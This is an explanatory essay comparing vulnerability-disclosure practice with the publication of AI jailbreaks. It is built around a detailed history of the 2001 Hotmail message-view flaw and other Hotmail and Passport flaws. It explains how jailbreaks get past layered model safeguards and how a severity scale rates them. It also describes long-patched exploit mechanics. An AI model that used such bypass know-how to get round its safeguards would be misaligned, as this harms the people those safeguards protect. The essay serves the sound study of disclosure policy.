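# Publishing jailbreaks before a fix, compared with the 2001 Hotmail flaw

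## What do disclosure, patch and jailbreak mean?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in a computer system, whether they are the company that can repair it, the system's users or the public. Security researchers disagree about who should hear first, how soon and in how much detail, and they disagree most when someone publishes before a repair exists. In August 2001, instructions for reading other people's messages on Hotmail, Microsoft's web-based email service, appeared before the flaw was fixed. People who find ways to get forbidden help out of an AI model now face the same choice of whether to publish at once or tell the company and wait.

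### Flaw, instructions, repair

Suppose a gym's lockers have loose latches, so that a door springs open if someone lifts it while turning the handle. The loose latch is a vulnerability. A note explaining how to lift and turn is an exploit. A small steel plate that holds the latch in place is a patch.

In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner meant to prevent. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of such flaws since 1988. Its 2017 guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition is deliberately broad and covers bad design and careless configuration as well as programming errors.

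An exploit is software, or a set of written steps a person can follow by hand, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. CERT/CC uses the word only for software. A patch is a change to a program's code that removes the vulnerability. Until there is a patch, users may have a workaround, which leaves the flaw in place but helps them avoid it. For example, the gym can tell members to leave their wallets at the front desk.

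Two more terms, rediscovery and variant, often come up in arguments about secrecy. Rediscovery is when someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, as when another gym member notices the loose latch without having seen the note. A variant is a changed form of a known attack that works even after a repair has blocked the original. If the steel plate stops the lift but not a sharp push from below, the push is a variant.

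### Three policies

Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* includes some intermediate options, such as a private notice to a vendor's customers or a public warning without technical details. Most of the debate, though, is over three policies.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a vulnerability as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. The publication usually includes a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. The vendor, the company that makes the product, may get less than a day's notice or none. Supporters say full disclosure protects users, who can stop using a product once they know it is flawed, and that it gets flaws repaired. Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, argued on economic grounds that a vulnerability costs a software company's customers far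 more than it costs the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, and people who want a repair have to make that problem worse. Supporters also argue, according to CERT/CC, that other researchers need the details to reproduce and confirm a finding. Schneier concedes that criminals who didn't already know about the flaw learn of it at the same time as everyone else, but he thinks full disclosure is worth that risk most of the time.

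Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The time in between is the embargo, when those who know of the vulnerability agree not to publish it. Supporters of this policy also say they are protecting users, from attackers who would read the announcement before anyone could act on it. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem but not what to do about it can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Even when the embargo ends, the parties typically hold back the proof of concept to slow down anyone building an attack.

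Embargoes have their own risks. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for companies that receive reports. It cautions that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may rediscover the flaw in the meantime. Embargoes with many participants are also more likely to leak. Schneier accepts that giving vendors a head start is a good idea, but only as long as full disclosure remains a threat, because a vendor would have little reason to hurry if the finder could never publish.

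Coordinated disclosure used to be called responsible disclosure, and some people still call it that. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the name changed because vendors and finders couldn't agree on what was responsible. Vendors called it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders called it irresponsible to be slow with the patch. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that in "responsible" disclosure the finder sets the timetable and the vendor has to keep up, while in coordinated disclosure the two negotiate.

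The remaining policy is no disclosure, in which the finder says nothing in public. Sometimes a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids talking, requires this silence. According to CERT/CC, vendors who prefer silence want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press. Some finders keep quiet because they hope no attacker will come across the flaw, and others because they plan to use or sell the exploit. It is hard to say how well silence works because the flaws stay hidden. CISA tells companies to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes, in which a vendor repairs a vulnerability without ever mentioning it.

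### Who has to install the fix

A fix protects nobody until someone applies it, and how long the danger lasts depends heavily on who applies it.

With software that people run on their own machines, the vendor releases a patch and each user has to install it. CERT/CC notes that there is often a lag between the two. Users are therefore at risk both before the patch exists and after its release, until they install it. The release can even increase the risk for those who are slow to install the patch, because an attacker who studies it may be able to work out what it repairs and build an exploit.

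A website or cloud service runs on its operator's computers. The operator is both the vendor and the one who installs the fix, so customers don't have to do anything. Hotmail was a service of this kind, and so is a hosted AI model, which runs on its provider's servers. The provider is the company that trains a model or offers it to users, and is the counterpart of a software vendor.

Central repair removes most of the dangerous period between a fix's release and its installation, but it leaves users with less they can do before the fix. They cannot patch the service themselves and can rarely change its settings in a way that helps. Mostly they can stop using it or remove whatever they have stored there. One objection to silent fixes in ordinary software is that people are slow to install an update when nobody has told them why it matters. A silent central repair still reaches everyone, but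 users don't learn that they were exposed.

Open-weight models fit neither description. Anyone can download their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the maker cannot recall or change the copies. The maker can release a better-protected version, but unlike someone who patches a laptop to protect it, a person who wants harmful help has no reason to switch to a version that refuses. Whoever runs the copy also decides which filters, if any, run beside it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, singles out open-weight models as the ones whose misuse is harder to prevent and to trace.

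### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how a user surrounds a request that the model would otherwise refuse with additional content, and the model answers. In software security terms, the jailbreak is the exploit and the gap in the safeguards is the vulnerability, though people often use "jailbreak" loosely for both. The distinction matters for publication because a researcher can often describe a software flaw without including the attack program, while the complete description of a jailbreak may be text that a reader could copy and use. A researcher who wants to hold back the exploit therefore has to stay fairly general.

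Using a jailbreak is different from breaking into someone's account. An intruder gets what belongs to the account's owner, such as messages, files, or the ability to write in the owner's name. The 2001 Hotmail flaw exposed people's mail in this way. Someone using a jailbreak can work from their own account without touching anyone else's data. They get help, for instance with writing malicious software, and the people it eventually harms may never have used the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, place access to other users' accounts among the more traditional cybersecurity issues, apart from jailbreaks.

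The rule that the attacker breaks is also less clear with a jailbreak than with the Hotmail flaw. A stranger clearly should not read your email, but whether a model should help someone probe a network for weaknesses depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual use means that the answer is useful to both attackers and defenders. People can therefore look at the same output and disagree about whether any safeguard has failed.

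A safeguard is anything a provider uses to stop harmful use of a model, and providers rarely rely on one. For Fable 5, Anthropic names four layers:

- Access controls limit who can use a model, or particular abilities of it.
- Safety training shapes the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests. Another name for this is refusal training.
- Classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers, and block or reroute those that they score as dangerous.
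- Offline monitoring looks for misuse outside the live conversation. It cannot take back an answer, but it can give the provider grounds to ban an account.

Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. The provider chooses how strict to make each layer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and users see this as the model turning down reasonable questions.

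Because the layers are separate, getting past one may not get a user very far. When a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue despite its refusals, and that the classifiers guarding against the most serious risks run independently of the model. By that standard, the method did not jailbreak the safety systems. It might well count as a jailbreak under a looser definition that includes getting any help the model was trained to refuse. A provider has an interest in the strict definition and a finder in the loose one, so readers have reason to ask which layers an announced jailbreak got past. Repairs also differ by layer and may require retraining a model or a classifier, whereas a software vendor would correct a line of code.

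Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak works on a wide variety of harmful requests, and a narrow one works on only one or a few. CNAS and Anthropic use "universal" differently. CNAS uses it when the same added text works on many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, uses it for a method that unlocks a wide range of abilities within that single field, so a jailbreak it calls universal might not work on requests about chemical weapons.

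### The time between publication and fix

Suppose someone publishes a working exploit on Monday and the system's owner fixes the flaw on Thursday. Who gains from those three days, and who loses?

Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can affect attackers who had never heard of it, attackers who had already found it, the system's users, the company, the finder, and other researchers who want to check the result or build on it. Publishing a jailbreak can also affect outsiders, since the model's help might be used against them. How these groups fare depends on factors that would have to be measured: how likely others were to rediscover the flaw, whether publicity speeds up the repair, what people can do with a warning, and whether the repair also stops variants.

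Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on the last factor, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a secret jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the model has not changed. The scale measures danger to the outside world and does not account for whether publication made the provider work faster.

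## What happened when the Hotmail flaw was published in August 2001?

On Saturday, August 18, 2001, someone using the name Digital-Vortex posted a message titled "Hotmail message view exploit" to Bugtraq, a public mailing list where security researchers published vulnerabilities in detail. Digital-Vortex belonged to a group called Root Core, which also put instructions and a scanning program on its website. BetaNews' *Hotmail Flaw Raises Questions Over XP Security* describes Root Core's members as computer security experts. *Hobo Hotmail Scanner* (2001), a post on the hacking news site Hack In The Box, describes them as very young.

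Hotmail had more than 110 million active accounts at the time, by Microsoft's count. Microsoft was also about to release Windows XP, which relied on Passport, the sign-in system that Hotmail used. As a result, BetaNews noted, the press paid close attention to even minor security incidents at Hotmail.

### How the flaw worked

A user's browser opened a Hotmail message by requesting a web address that contained the account's username and a number identifying the message. Root Core found that anyone logged in to Hotmail could read someone else's message by entering an address with that person's username and the correct message number.

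Hotmail evidently checked that the visitor was logged in, but not that the message belonged to the visitor. Any logged-in user could therefore read someone else's message by supplying that person's username and the message number, without their password.

Thomas Greene, who covered the flaw for The Register, a British technology news site, tried Root Core's program and got it to work on the third attempt. HITB's *The Register's 'Hacking Hotmail made easy' is a misleading* (2001) quotes his description at length. The description is evidence that someone outside the group had confirmed the flaw.

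Greene also found that an intruder could only read messages. The reply and delete buttons on the stolen page sent the intruder back to their own account. Clarke and Foreman reported in the New Zealand Herald that the method gave no access to the inbox or any other part of the account. An attacker therefore couldn't pick from a list of someone's messages, and had to know or guess the number of each one they wanted to read.

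The username was easy to find because it was the part of the email address before the @ sign, so the message number was the only real obstacle.

### Guessing a message number

BetaNews reported that message numbers were 10 or 11 digits long, but Hotmail did not assign them at random, so they were easier to guess than their length suggests. According to the Bugtraq post, users could see roughly when each number had been used by looking in their own inboxes. One of the post's three examples, MSG997936971.27, had arrived on August 16, 2001. The others had arrived on August 1, 2001, and December 4, 2000.

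The next day, a subscriber who signed as Jome explained to the list that the nine digits before the dot were a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970 (Jome, 2001, *Re: Hotmail message view exploit*). The examples support this, since 997936971 converts to 4:42:51 a.m. Greenwich time on August 16, 2001, and the other two numbers also convert to the dates in the post. An attacker who knew when a message had arrived therefore knew most of its number.

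Jome still doubted that the attack was practical, because even someone who knew the minute of arrival might have thousands of numbers to try. Scott Gifford (2001) replied in the same thread that a known minute left only 60 candidates, one for each second. A known hour left 3,600, and a known day left 86,400.

These figures leave out the digits after the dot, which nobody in the exchange could explain for certain. Jome suggested that they counted the messages received within the same second. Gifford considered whether they were hundredths of a second, which would mean a hundred times as many candidates. But two of the three examples ended in 27, and the chance of two given messages sharing the same hundredth would be 1 in 100. Gifford also thought it unlikely that 27 messages had arrived in the same second twice, and guessed that the digits recorded some kind of status. The search time would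 then grow only in proportion to the number of status codes, and an attacker could try the common ones first.

Root Core's program, the Hobo Hotmail Scanner, automated the guessing. Greene found it clunky and put its speed at about one message page per second, and Clarke and Foreman reported the same rate from Root Core itself. At that speed, Gifford's sums translate directly into waiting times:

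| What the attacker knows | Numbers to try | Time needed | Numbers to try if the suffix is hundredths of a second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minute of arrival | 60 | 1 minute | 6,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| The hour | 3,600 | 1 hour | 360,000 | 4 days 4 hours |
| The day | 86,400 | 1 day | 8,640,000 | 100 days |

The times are for trying every candidate. Someone looking for one particular message would find it halfway through on average.

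Some of the press coverage made the attack sound harder than this. BetaNews wrote that a hacker would need to know the exact second a message was sent. SANS (2001), a security training organisation, wrote in its emailed news digest that the attacker needed the precise time the message was read. The examples on Bugtraq suggest that the relevant time was when the message arrived, and the scanner was meant to remove the need to know the exact second.

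### How likely was abuse?

Microsoft responded in a statement to BetaNews. Mark Wain, a product manager for MSN, the division that ran Hotmail, called the flaw extremely difficult to exploit. He said an attacker would have to make "thousands if not tens of thousands of attempts" to guess a valid message number, and even then would have only part of what they needed.

Wain's estimate is reasonable but less comforting than it sounds, because the scanner could make 10,000 attempts in under three hours and 50,000 in about 14. Greene noted that it could run in the background while its user did something else. If the missing part Wain meant was the username, anyone who had ever exchanged email with the victim already had it.

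Matt Bostwick, a spokesman for the New Zealand internet company Xtra, which gave its customers access to Hotmail, told Clarke and Foreman that exploiting the flaw was "theoretically possible but mathematically insignificant". Whether that is fair depends on what the attacker wanted. Suppose the victim's mailbox held 50 messages that had arrived at scattered times over the past 30 days. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so an attacker who had the right suffix but knew nothing about the times would hit a message about once in every 52,000 tries. That is one message for every 14 hours of scanning, and the attacker could not choose which message. If the suffix was hundredths of a second, a hit would take about two months.

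So the flaw was of little use for reading strangers' mail in bulk, and BetaNews was probably right that the method ruled out widespread abuse. It was much more useful against one person whose habits the attacker knew. A jealous partner or a colleague might well know that an email had arrived just after lunch on Tuesday, and an hour's scanning would cover that period. HITB's writer assumed that such people would use the scanner, and joked about those who wanted to see whom their latest girlfriend was emailing.

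Jeremiah Grossman, who had worked on Yahoo's security auditing team, told BetaNews that the problem was bigger than most reports had indicated. Many websites emailed passwords to users who had forgotten them. If such an email went to a Hotmail account, Grossman said, an attacker could use the flaw to read it.

Grossman's example weakens Microsoft's argument considerably. Wain's estimate assumed that the attacker didn't know when a message had arrived. But if a site emails a password reminder at anyone's request, the attacker can request one and so choose when it arrives. If delivery takes up to five minutes, there are 300 seconds to try, which takes five minutes of scanning. Even if the suffix was hundredths of a second, the search would take a little over eight hours. The intruder would then have a password to another service, where they could do more than read. The number of Hotmail users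 exposed in this way is unknown, since it depended on which other sites they used and how those sites handled lost passwords.

Clarke and Foreman reported that the attack would leave a clear trail back to the malicious user's own account, and SANS also mentioned a trail. That might have deterred someone using their everyday account, but it would have worried someone with a new account under a false name less, since any Hotmail account would do.

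Users could do little to protect themselves in the meantime. Bostwick suggested changing passwords often and mixing letters with numbers, but this would not have stopped the attack, which didn't involve the victim's password. Deleting sensitive messages would have helped, as would having password reminders sent to an address at another company.

### From publication to repair

The dated records give this sequence:

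- **Saturday, August 18:** Digital-Vortex's post appears on Bugtraq.
- **Sunday, August 19:** Jome and Gifford work out the message numbers on the list. BetaNews dates Root Core's publication to late that night.
- **Monday, August 20:** HITB quotes The Register's story and complains that it makes a mountain out of a molehill.
- **Tuesday, August 21:** BetaNews carries Microsoft's statement. InfoSec News, a mailing list that forwards press articles, sends out The Register's story. The scanner has a few hours of popularity.
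- **Wednesday, August 22:** InfoSec News forwards an article headed "Microsoft plugs Hotmail security hole". Digital-Vortex writes on Root Core's website that Hotmail seems to have fixed the bug.
- **Wednesday, August 29:** SANS lists "Hotmail Hole Repaired" among the week's news, citing press reports from August 20 and 21.

The records disagree about when the flaw became public. The archive's list of messages, which puts the original Bugtraq post on Saturday, is better evidence than BetaNews's "late Sunday night". BetaNews's time cannot be right for the Bugtraq post, because Jome was already quoting it at 7:36 on Sunday evening (UTC+2), which was early afternoon in New York. Perhaps Root Core put the full instructions on its own site a day after posting to the list, or perhaps BetaNews had the time wrong.

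The date of the repair is also slightly uncertain. In the statement BetaNews quoted, Wain wrote about future changes, saying that Microsoft was looking for ways to "raise this bar even higher". The same article's account of the flaw ends with a report that the hole "has since been fixed", but BetaNews marked the article as updated, so that sentence may have been added later. The headline in *Information Security News* (2001), the InfoSec News list's archive for August, shows that the press was reporting a fix by August 22. SANS attributes the news to a Microsoft representative and cites sources dated no later than August 21.

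Digital-Vortex wrote, "As far as i can tell hotmail has fixed the bug ...". The remark is tentative but useful, because Microsoft had an obvious interest in announcing that the problem was over, while Digital-Vortex could test the exploit and had no motive to flatter the company. Clarke and Foreman provided further evidence of a fix when they downloaded Root Core's instructions and found that the links for viewing Hotmail messages no longer worked. Three weeks later, The Register's *Hotmail vulnerable to JavaScript exploit* described the August flaw as one that Microsoft had "swiftly fixed".

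If the repair was in place on August 21, about three days had passed since the Bugtraq post. The gap may have been a day longer or shorter, because none of these reports includes the time of day. The repair was central, so it protected every account at once.

It is less clear what Microsoft changed. The thorough repair would have been to check that each requested message belonged to the person requesting it, so that a correct guess would not have opened someone else's message. Microsoft could also have made the message numbers longer or random, which would fit Wain's comment about raising the bar. That would have made guessing impractical, but someone who learned a number another way might still have been able to open the message. Digital-Vortex's report that the exploit had stopped working is consistent with either repair.

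### Had Root Core told Microsoft?

Wain criticised Root Core for not notifying Microsoft before publishing information that could harm users. Root Core claimed on its website that it had alerted the company. BetaNews reported both claims but did not establish which was correct.

In the statement, Wain referred to the "proof of concept" code "which the poster has given us". Read literally, this means that someone from Root Core had sent the code to Microsoft, but Wain may have meant only that the group had made it available to everyone by publishing it. Even the literal reading doesn't establish whether Microsoft received the code before or after the Bugtraq post.

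The two claims may both be true. If a member of Root Core wrote to a general Hotmail address on the Friday and published on the Saturday, the group could honestly say it had told Microsoft, even if Wain was right that nobody responsible for security had heard about it. A dated email or an acknowledgement from Microsoft would settle the question, but neither side is known to have produced one.

Root Core's release was full disclosure whether or not Microsoft got any warning, which is the only point in dispute. The group published working instructions and a program while the flaw was still open, and there is no sign that it had agreed on a deadline with Microsoft or waited for one to pass.

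### How far the instructions spread

The news spread quickly for 2001. Within two days, The Register had described the attack in enough detail to understand it. Smith's *Hacking Hotmail made easy* reproduced The Register's opening paragraphs on Linux.com, a site for Linux users, and HITB reproduced a longer passage. SANS's digest lists articles by the BBC, Computerworld and ZDNet, and New Scientist also covered the flaw.

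HITB complained on August 20 that The Register had exaggerated. But in the passage HITB quoted, Greene had written that the need to guess message numbers "very much limited" the danger, and had advised readers to enjoy the program as a proof of concept. Greene had also called the flaw a major hole in Hotmail's security. Both judgements can be right, because showing private mail to the wrong person is a serious fault even if it is tedious to exploit.

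Reading about the flaw did not give people everything they needed to use it. The paragraphs on Linux.com explain that an attacker combines a username with a message number, but they do not give the address. SANS's four-sentence summary has no technical detail beyond what an attacker would need to know. Readers had to get working instructions from Root Core or from someone who had copied its material, and many evidently did. HITB reported that the scanner became very popular for a few hours on August 21 and that the traffic badly slowed Root Core's website. Clarke and Foreman wrote that the details spread quickly after the group posted them, and their own download shows that the instructions were still available after the attack had stopped working.

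BetaNews reported that the number of accounts accessed was unknown, and neither Microsoft nor Root Core seems to have published a figure later. Microsoft could probably have worked one out. Every intrusion required a logged-in account to request a message belonging to a different account, usually after many failed requests made at one per second. These requests would have stood out in Hotmail's server logs, if Microsoft kept them in enough detail, and are presumably the trail that the reports mentioned. If Microsoft did count the accounts, its figure would be the best evidence of how much harm the publication did.

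The available evidence supports only a rough judgement. Some people very likely read other people's mail, since the scanner worked and was briefly popular. Large numbers of successful intrusions are unlikely, because the scanner was slow and awkward and Microsoft closed the hole within about a day of the rush to download the scanner. Many people who tried it may also have given up before it found anything.

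### The popular account

HITB's writer predicted on August 22 that few people would remember the exploit for long. People did remember it, but the popular account today is far more dramatic. In that account, dozens of newspapers and hundreds of websites had published exact descriptions of the attack by the time Microsoft repaired the flaw, tens of thousands of hackers ran rampant across Hotmail, and millions of accounts were open to tampering between August 7 and August 31.

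The account is right that anyone with a Hotmail login could call up another account's message with the right username and message number. It is also right that the flaw exposed millions of accounts, since it presumably affected all 110 million, though this doesn't mean that anyone broke into them all. "Tampering" is wrong, because an intruder could not change or delete anything in the victim's mailbox.

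The figures for press coverage look inflated. The twelve outlets named so far include the two mailing lists and the sites that copied The Register, and only one, the New Zealand Herald, is a newspaper. There was certainly more coverage, and hundreds of websites may have mentioned the flaw. But several of the twelve gave only a summary, so every mention should not be counted as an exact description of the attack.

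There is even less evidence that tens of thousands of hackers used the exploit. It is plausible that tens of thousands of people read about the flaw, and perhaps that thousands visited Root Core's page. But if 10,000 people had run the scanner at the same time, Hotmail would have received 10,000 extra requests every second, or 36 million an hour. HITB reported that Root Core's website, not Hotmail, was struggling under the load.

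The claim that Hotmail accounts were exposed from August 7 to August 31 is poorly supported. It is based on two articles, The Register's "Hacking Hotmail made easy" and New Scientist's "Hotmail hole leaves email open to view", published on August 20 and 21. Neither could have reported that accounts remained exposed until August 31, and by August 22 both the press and Digital-Vortex were describing the flaw as fixed. The August 7 starting date is also doubtful, because it is eleven days before the Bugtraq post.

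The dates may come from other Hotmail stories that month. On August 8, McWilliams (2001) reported in *Microsoft's Hotmail Is Red Hot From Worm* that a computer worm had infected some of the service's machines. On August 31, a news article, which HITB's *hotmail hacked yet again microsoft thankful* (2001) reproduces, described separate flaws that Grossman had found. Someone who treated the three stories as one would get almost exactly the range in the popular account, though this explanation is a guess.

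The popular account may understate the problem. Public instructions were available for about three days before the fix, but the flaw existed before Root Core published it, and it's not known for how long. One of the example messages on Bugtraq had arrived in December 2000, which suggests that Hotmail was already numbering messages by time of arrival more than eight months before the post. If it also failed to check who owned them, anyone who noticed the pattern could have read other people's mail during those months without attracting attention.

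## Did it matter whether Microsoft was told first?

Microsoft complained that Root Core had published without warning the company, but Root Core said it had given a warning. Between 1998 and 2003, other people found serious flaws in Hotmail, or in the Passport sign-in system behind it, and made different choices about whom to tell. The surviving records are good enough to compare six of these flaws.

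### Published after a short warning

Microsoft had some warning of the flaws of August 1998 and August 1999, although both look at first like cases of full disclosure without notice.

On Monday, August 24, 1998, Cervenka, a programmer in Edmonton, Canada, told Bugtraq in *Serious Security Hole in Hotmail* (1998) that Hotmail let the sender of an email put a small program in it. When the recipient opened the message, the program could imitate Hotmail's login page and send the attacker whatever the recipient typed. With the password, the attacker could read, send and delete mail, or lock the owner out. Cervenka put working code on a website, reasoning that publicity would speed up the repair and help users protect themselves. Barmann (1998) reported in *Bogus programs can lure users into giving up passwords* that Cervenka had already written to Hotmail and Microsoft late the week before and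 got only an automatic reply.

Publishing the flaw got a faster response. Microsoft confirmed it the same day and told members not to answer unexpected login prompts, which was advice they could use (Microsoft, 1998). *Microsoft Implements Broader Solution for Hotmail Security Issue* (Microsoft, 1998) dates a first fix to that Monday evening and a broader one to Wednesday night.

A year later, websites in Sweden and Britain published a few lines of code that let anyone who entered a Hotmail username read that person's mail and send messages in their name, without a password. According to InternetNews' *Hotmail Battles Security Glitch* (1999), reporters at the Swedish newspaper Expressen heard about the hole from readers and notified Microsoft early on Sunday, August 29. Expressen ran the story on Monday, and Microsoft took most of Hotmail offline and closed the hole that day. An Expressen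 reporter told the Guardian, in an article reproduced in Hack Story's *Hack de Hotmail*, that Microsoft had privately admitted the problem but neither warned users nor shut the service down until Monday.

So Microsoft left the flaw open for at least a day after the private warning, then fixed it within hours of the headlines. This is good evidence that publicity sped up the repair, though Microsoft's engineers may have been working on it since Sunday.

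The news coverage also led people to break into accounts. In Salon's *Hacker's remorse* (1999), a pseudonymous writer described seeing the story on CNN's website, finding the code within three minutes and reading a romantic rival's mail. Hotmail closed the hole about 40 minutes later. The writer had no programming background and presumably would not have read the rival's mail if the story had come out a day later.

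Other people had the code earlier. Salon's *Holey Hotmail* reported that it had circulated over the weekend and that many people had tried it. One website dated the code to June 1998, almost 15 months before the story broke. Salon's writer guessed instead that the hole came from test servers for Passport, which would make it only a few weeks old. Nobody seems to have established how old it was.

The repair held. Microsoft (1999) announced in October that an accounting firm had reviewed the source code, run tests and found the problem resolved. The review was not fully independent, because Microsoft and the privacy organisation TRUSTe had commissioned it, but there are no known reports of the same hole reopening.

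### Published after weeks of silence

Gregory Duchemin, a security consultant in Montreal, waited about a month before publishing. In *Messenger/Hotmail passwords at risk*, Duchemin (2001) told Bugtraq in July 2001 that Microsoft had not replied to an advisory about MSN Messenger, a chat program that used the same password as Hotmail. Messenger joined the password to a string of characters from the server, ran the result through a one-way scrambling function and sent only the output. Someone listening on the network could record the string and the output, then try passwords on their own computer until one produced the same output.

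Duchemin's program tried 2.6 million passwords a second. At that speed it needed 12 days to test every eight-character password made of lowercase letters and digits. Some older accounts still had shorter passwords, and testing every seven-character password of this kind would have taken a little over eight hours.

Jeffrey Baker, another subscriber, replied that an attacker can guess any function of a password this way, and asked what was new. Microsoft may have thought the same. There is no dated fix, and publication evidently didn't produce a quick one. Two years later, *Microsoft Urges Messenger Upgrade* (Hicks, 2003) reported that Microsoft would cut off old versions of Messenger over security concerns, but it isn't clear that Duchemin's flaw was one of those concerns. Fixing the flaw would probably have meant changing the program on every user's computer, not just Microsoft's servers.

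The Passport flaw of 2003 was much worse. A web address containing a victim's email address and the attacker's own made Passport send the attacker a link for resetting the victim's password. *Hotmail & Passport (.NET Accounts) Vulnerability* (Danka, 2003) published this web address on the evening of May 7. Muhammad Faisal Rauf Danka had found the flaw on April 12 and said that more than ten emails to Microsoft had received only automatic replies. In eWeek's *Millions of .Net Passport Accounts Put at Risk*, Microsoft product manager Adam Sohn said instead that the company had received only one message, which went to the inbox of its campus security guards, and that they forwarded it to the right people.

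Danka waited 25 days before publishing, and the repair then took one evening. CRN's *Microsoft Admits Passport Identity Service Was Vulnerable*, an Associated Press story, says Microsoft shut the address down just over an hour after the details appeared. Dan Carter wrote to Bugtraq the next day that the shutdown happened at about 11:30 p.m. If that was Pacific time, it was about three and a half hours after Danka sent the post.

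Danka was probably not the first to know about the flaw. He went looking for one because someone kept hijacking his account and a friend's, and he found it in about four minutes. According to CBS News' *Microsoft's Passport Flaw Fixed*, Microsoft first said it knew of no hijackings. It later told the Associated Press that it had locked a small number of accounts it believed someone had altered. Microsoft dated the flaw to September 2002 or earlier but had found no sign that anyone used it before April 2003.

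The Pakistani security group PakCERT also warned, in *Multiple Vulnerabilities found in Microsoft .Net Passport Services* (Ahmed, 2003), that attackers were already using the flaw. The group withheld the technical details because it believed there was no fix, apparently unaware that Danka had published them and Microsoft had acted. If the hijackers were using this flaw, Danka's silence kept it from new attackers for 25 days but did not protect the people whose accounts the hijackers were already taking.

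### Reported privately and fixed

Jeremiah Grossman, who had warned that the Root Core flaw exposed emailed passwords, had himself found a way to run a script in a Hotmail user's account. His company, WhiteHat Security, told Microsoft about it on the afternoon of August 21, 2001, and published the flaw after Microsoft fixed it. BetaNews' *New Hack Poses Threat to Popular Web Services* (2001) quotes a Microsoft spokesman as saying that the company fixed every Hotmail server in less than 12 hours and knew of no affected users.

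The security company Finjan did much the same in October 2003. Eliezer (2003), in *Finjan Software Discovers a New Critical Vulnerability In Microsoft Hotmail*, described a flaw that could have let an attacker build a worm, a program that would mail itself to everyone in a victim's address book. Microsoft fixed the flaw within 24 hours. Finjan then published an explanation but withheld the code for its demonstrations. Finjan sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but a Microsoft manager confirmed that the fix took no more than 24 hours, and an engineer at another company reproduced the flaw.

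| Finder and date | What an attacker could do | Who knew first | Time to a fix | Known abuse | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervenka, August 1998 | Steal a password with a false login page | Cervenka, as far as is known | Partial fix the same day, broader fix two days later | None reported | No, scripts got through again |
| Unknown, August 1999 | Read and send mail from any account | Unknown | At least a day after the private warning, hours after the news story | One published confession; many people tried the code | Yes, according to the commissioned review |
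| Duchemin, July 2001 | Work out a password from intercepted Messenger traffic | Duchemin, as far as is known | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |
| Grossman, August 2001 | Run a script in a victim's account | Grossman, as far as is known | Under 12 hours for the first hole | None known to Microsoft | No, a shorter script got through |
| Danka, May 2003 | Reset any Passport password | Probably the hijackers | 25 days after discovery, hours after publication | A small number of accounts | No known failure |
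| Finjan, October 2003 | Run a script, possibly a worm | Finjan, as far as is known | Within 24 hours | None reported | The filter failed in new ways in 2004 |

### Would a warning have helped in 2001?

Six cases are too few to establish how much publication speeds up a repair. The flaws also differed in severity, and Microsoft might quickly fix one that exposes 200 million accounts however it learns of it. Still, Microsoft usually made at least a partial fix within about a day of publication. Root Core's case took about three days, and Duchemin's flaw is the clear exception. Grossman and Finjan got equally fast repairs without publishing first.

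Private reporting looks unreliable mainly because some reports never reached anyone who could act on them. Cervenka and Danka got automatic replies. But a French security consultant known as FozZy said in *Huge Privacy Threats in Webmails and How Big Companies Handle* (2002) that Microsoft answered messages to its dedicated address for security reports in ten minutes to 24 hours. Writing as security companies may also have helped Grossman and Finjan, though that is a guess.

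Even a report to the right person could fail to get a flaw fixed. In *IP: Re: passport hacked*, Glover (2001) claimed to have told a senior Microsoft manager in person about a Passport flaw that was still open eight months later. Such failures become known only when the finder complains in public, so there may have been many more. Successful private reports can also go unrecorded if the company fixes the flaw and nobody mentions it.

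Publication didn't always get other companies to fix their holes either. FozZy also reported holes to Yahoo and to Vizzavi, a European web portal, and a French hacking newspaper then published them. By April 2002 Yahoo had repaired one of its two latest holes and Vizzavi had repaired nothing. However, a small French newspaper puts less pressure on a company than CNN does.

On this record, if Root Core had warned Microsoft's security team, Microsoft might well have fixed the flaw within a day or two, before anyone else had the scanner, though a warning sent to an ordinary Hotmail address could easily have gone unread.

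### Why the filter kept failing

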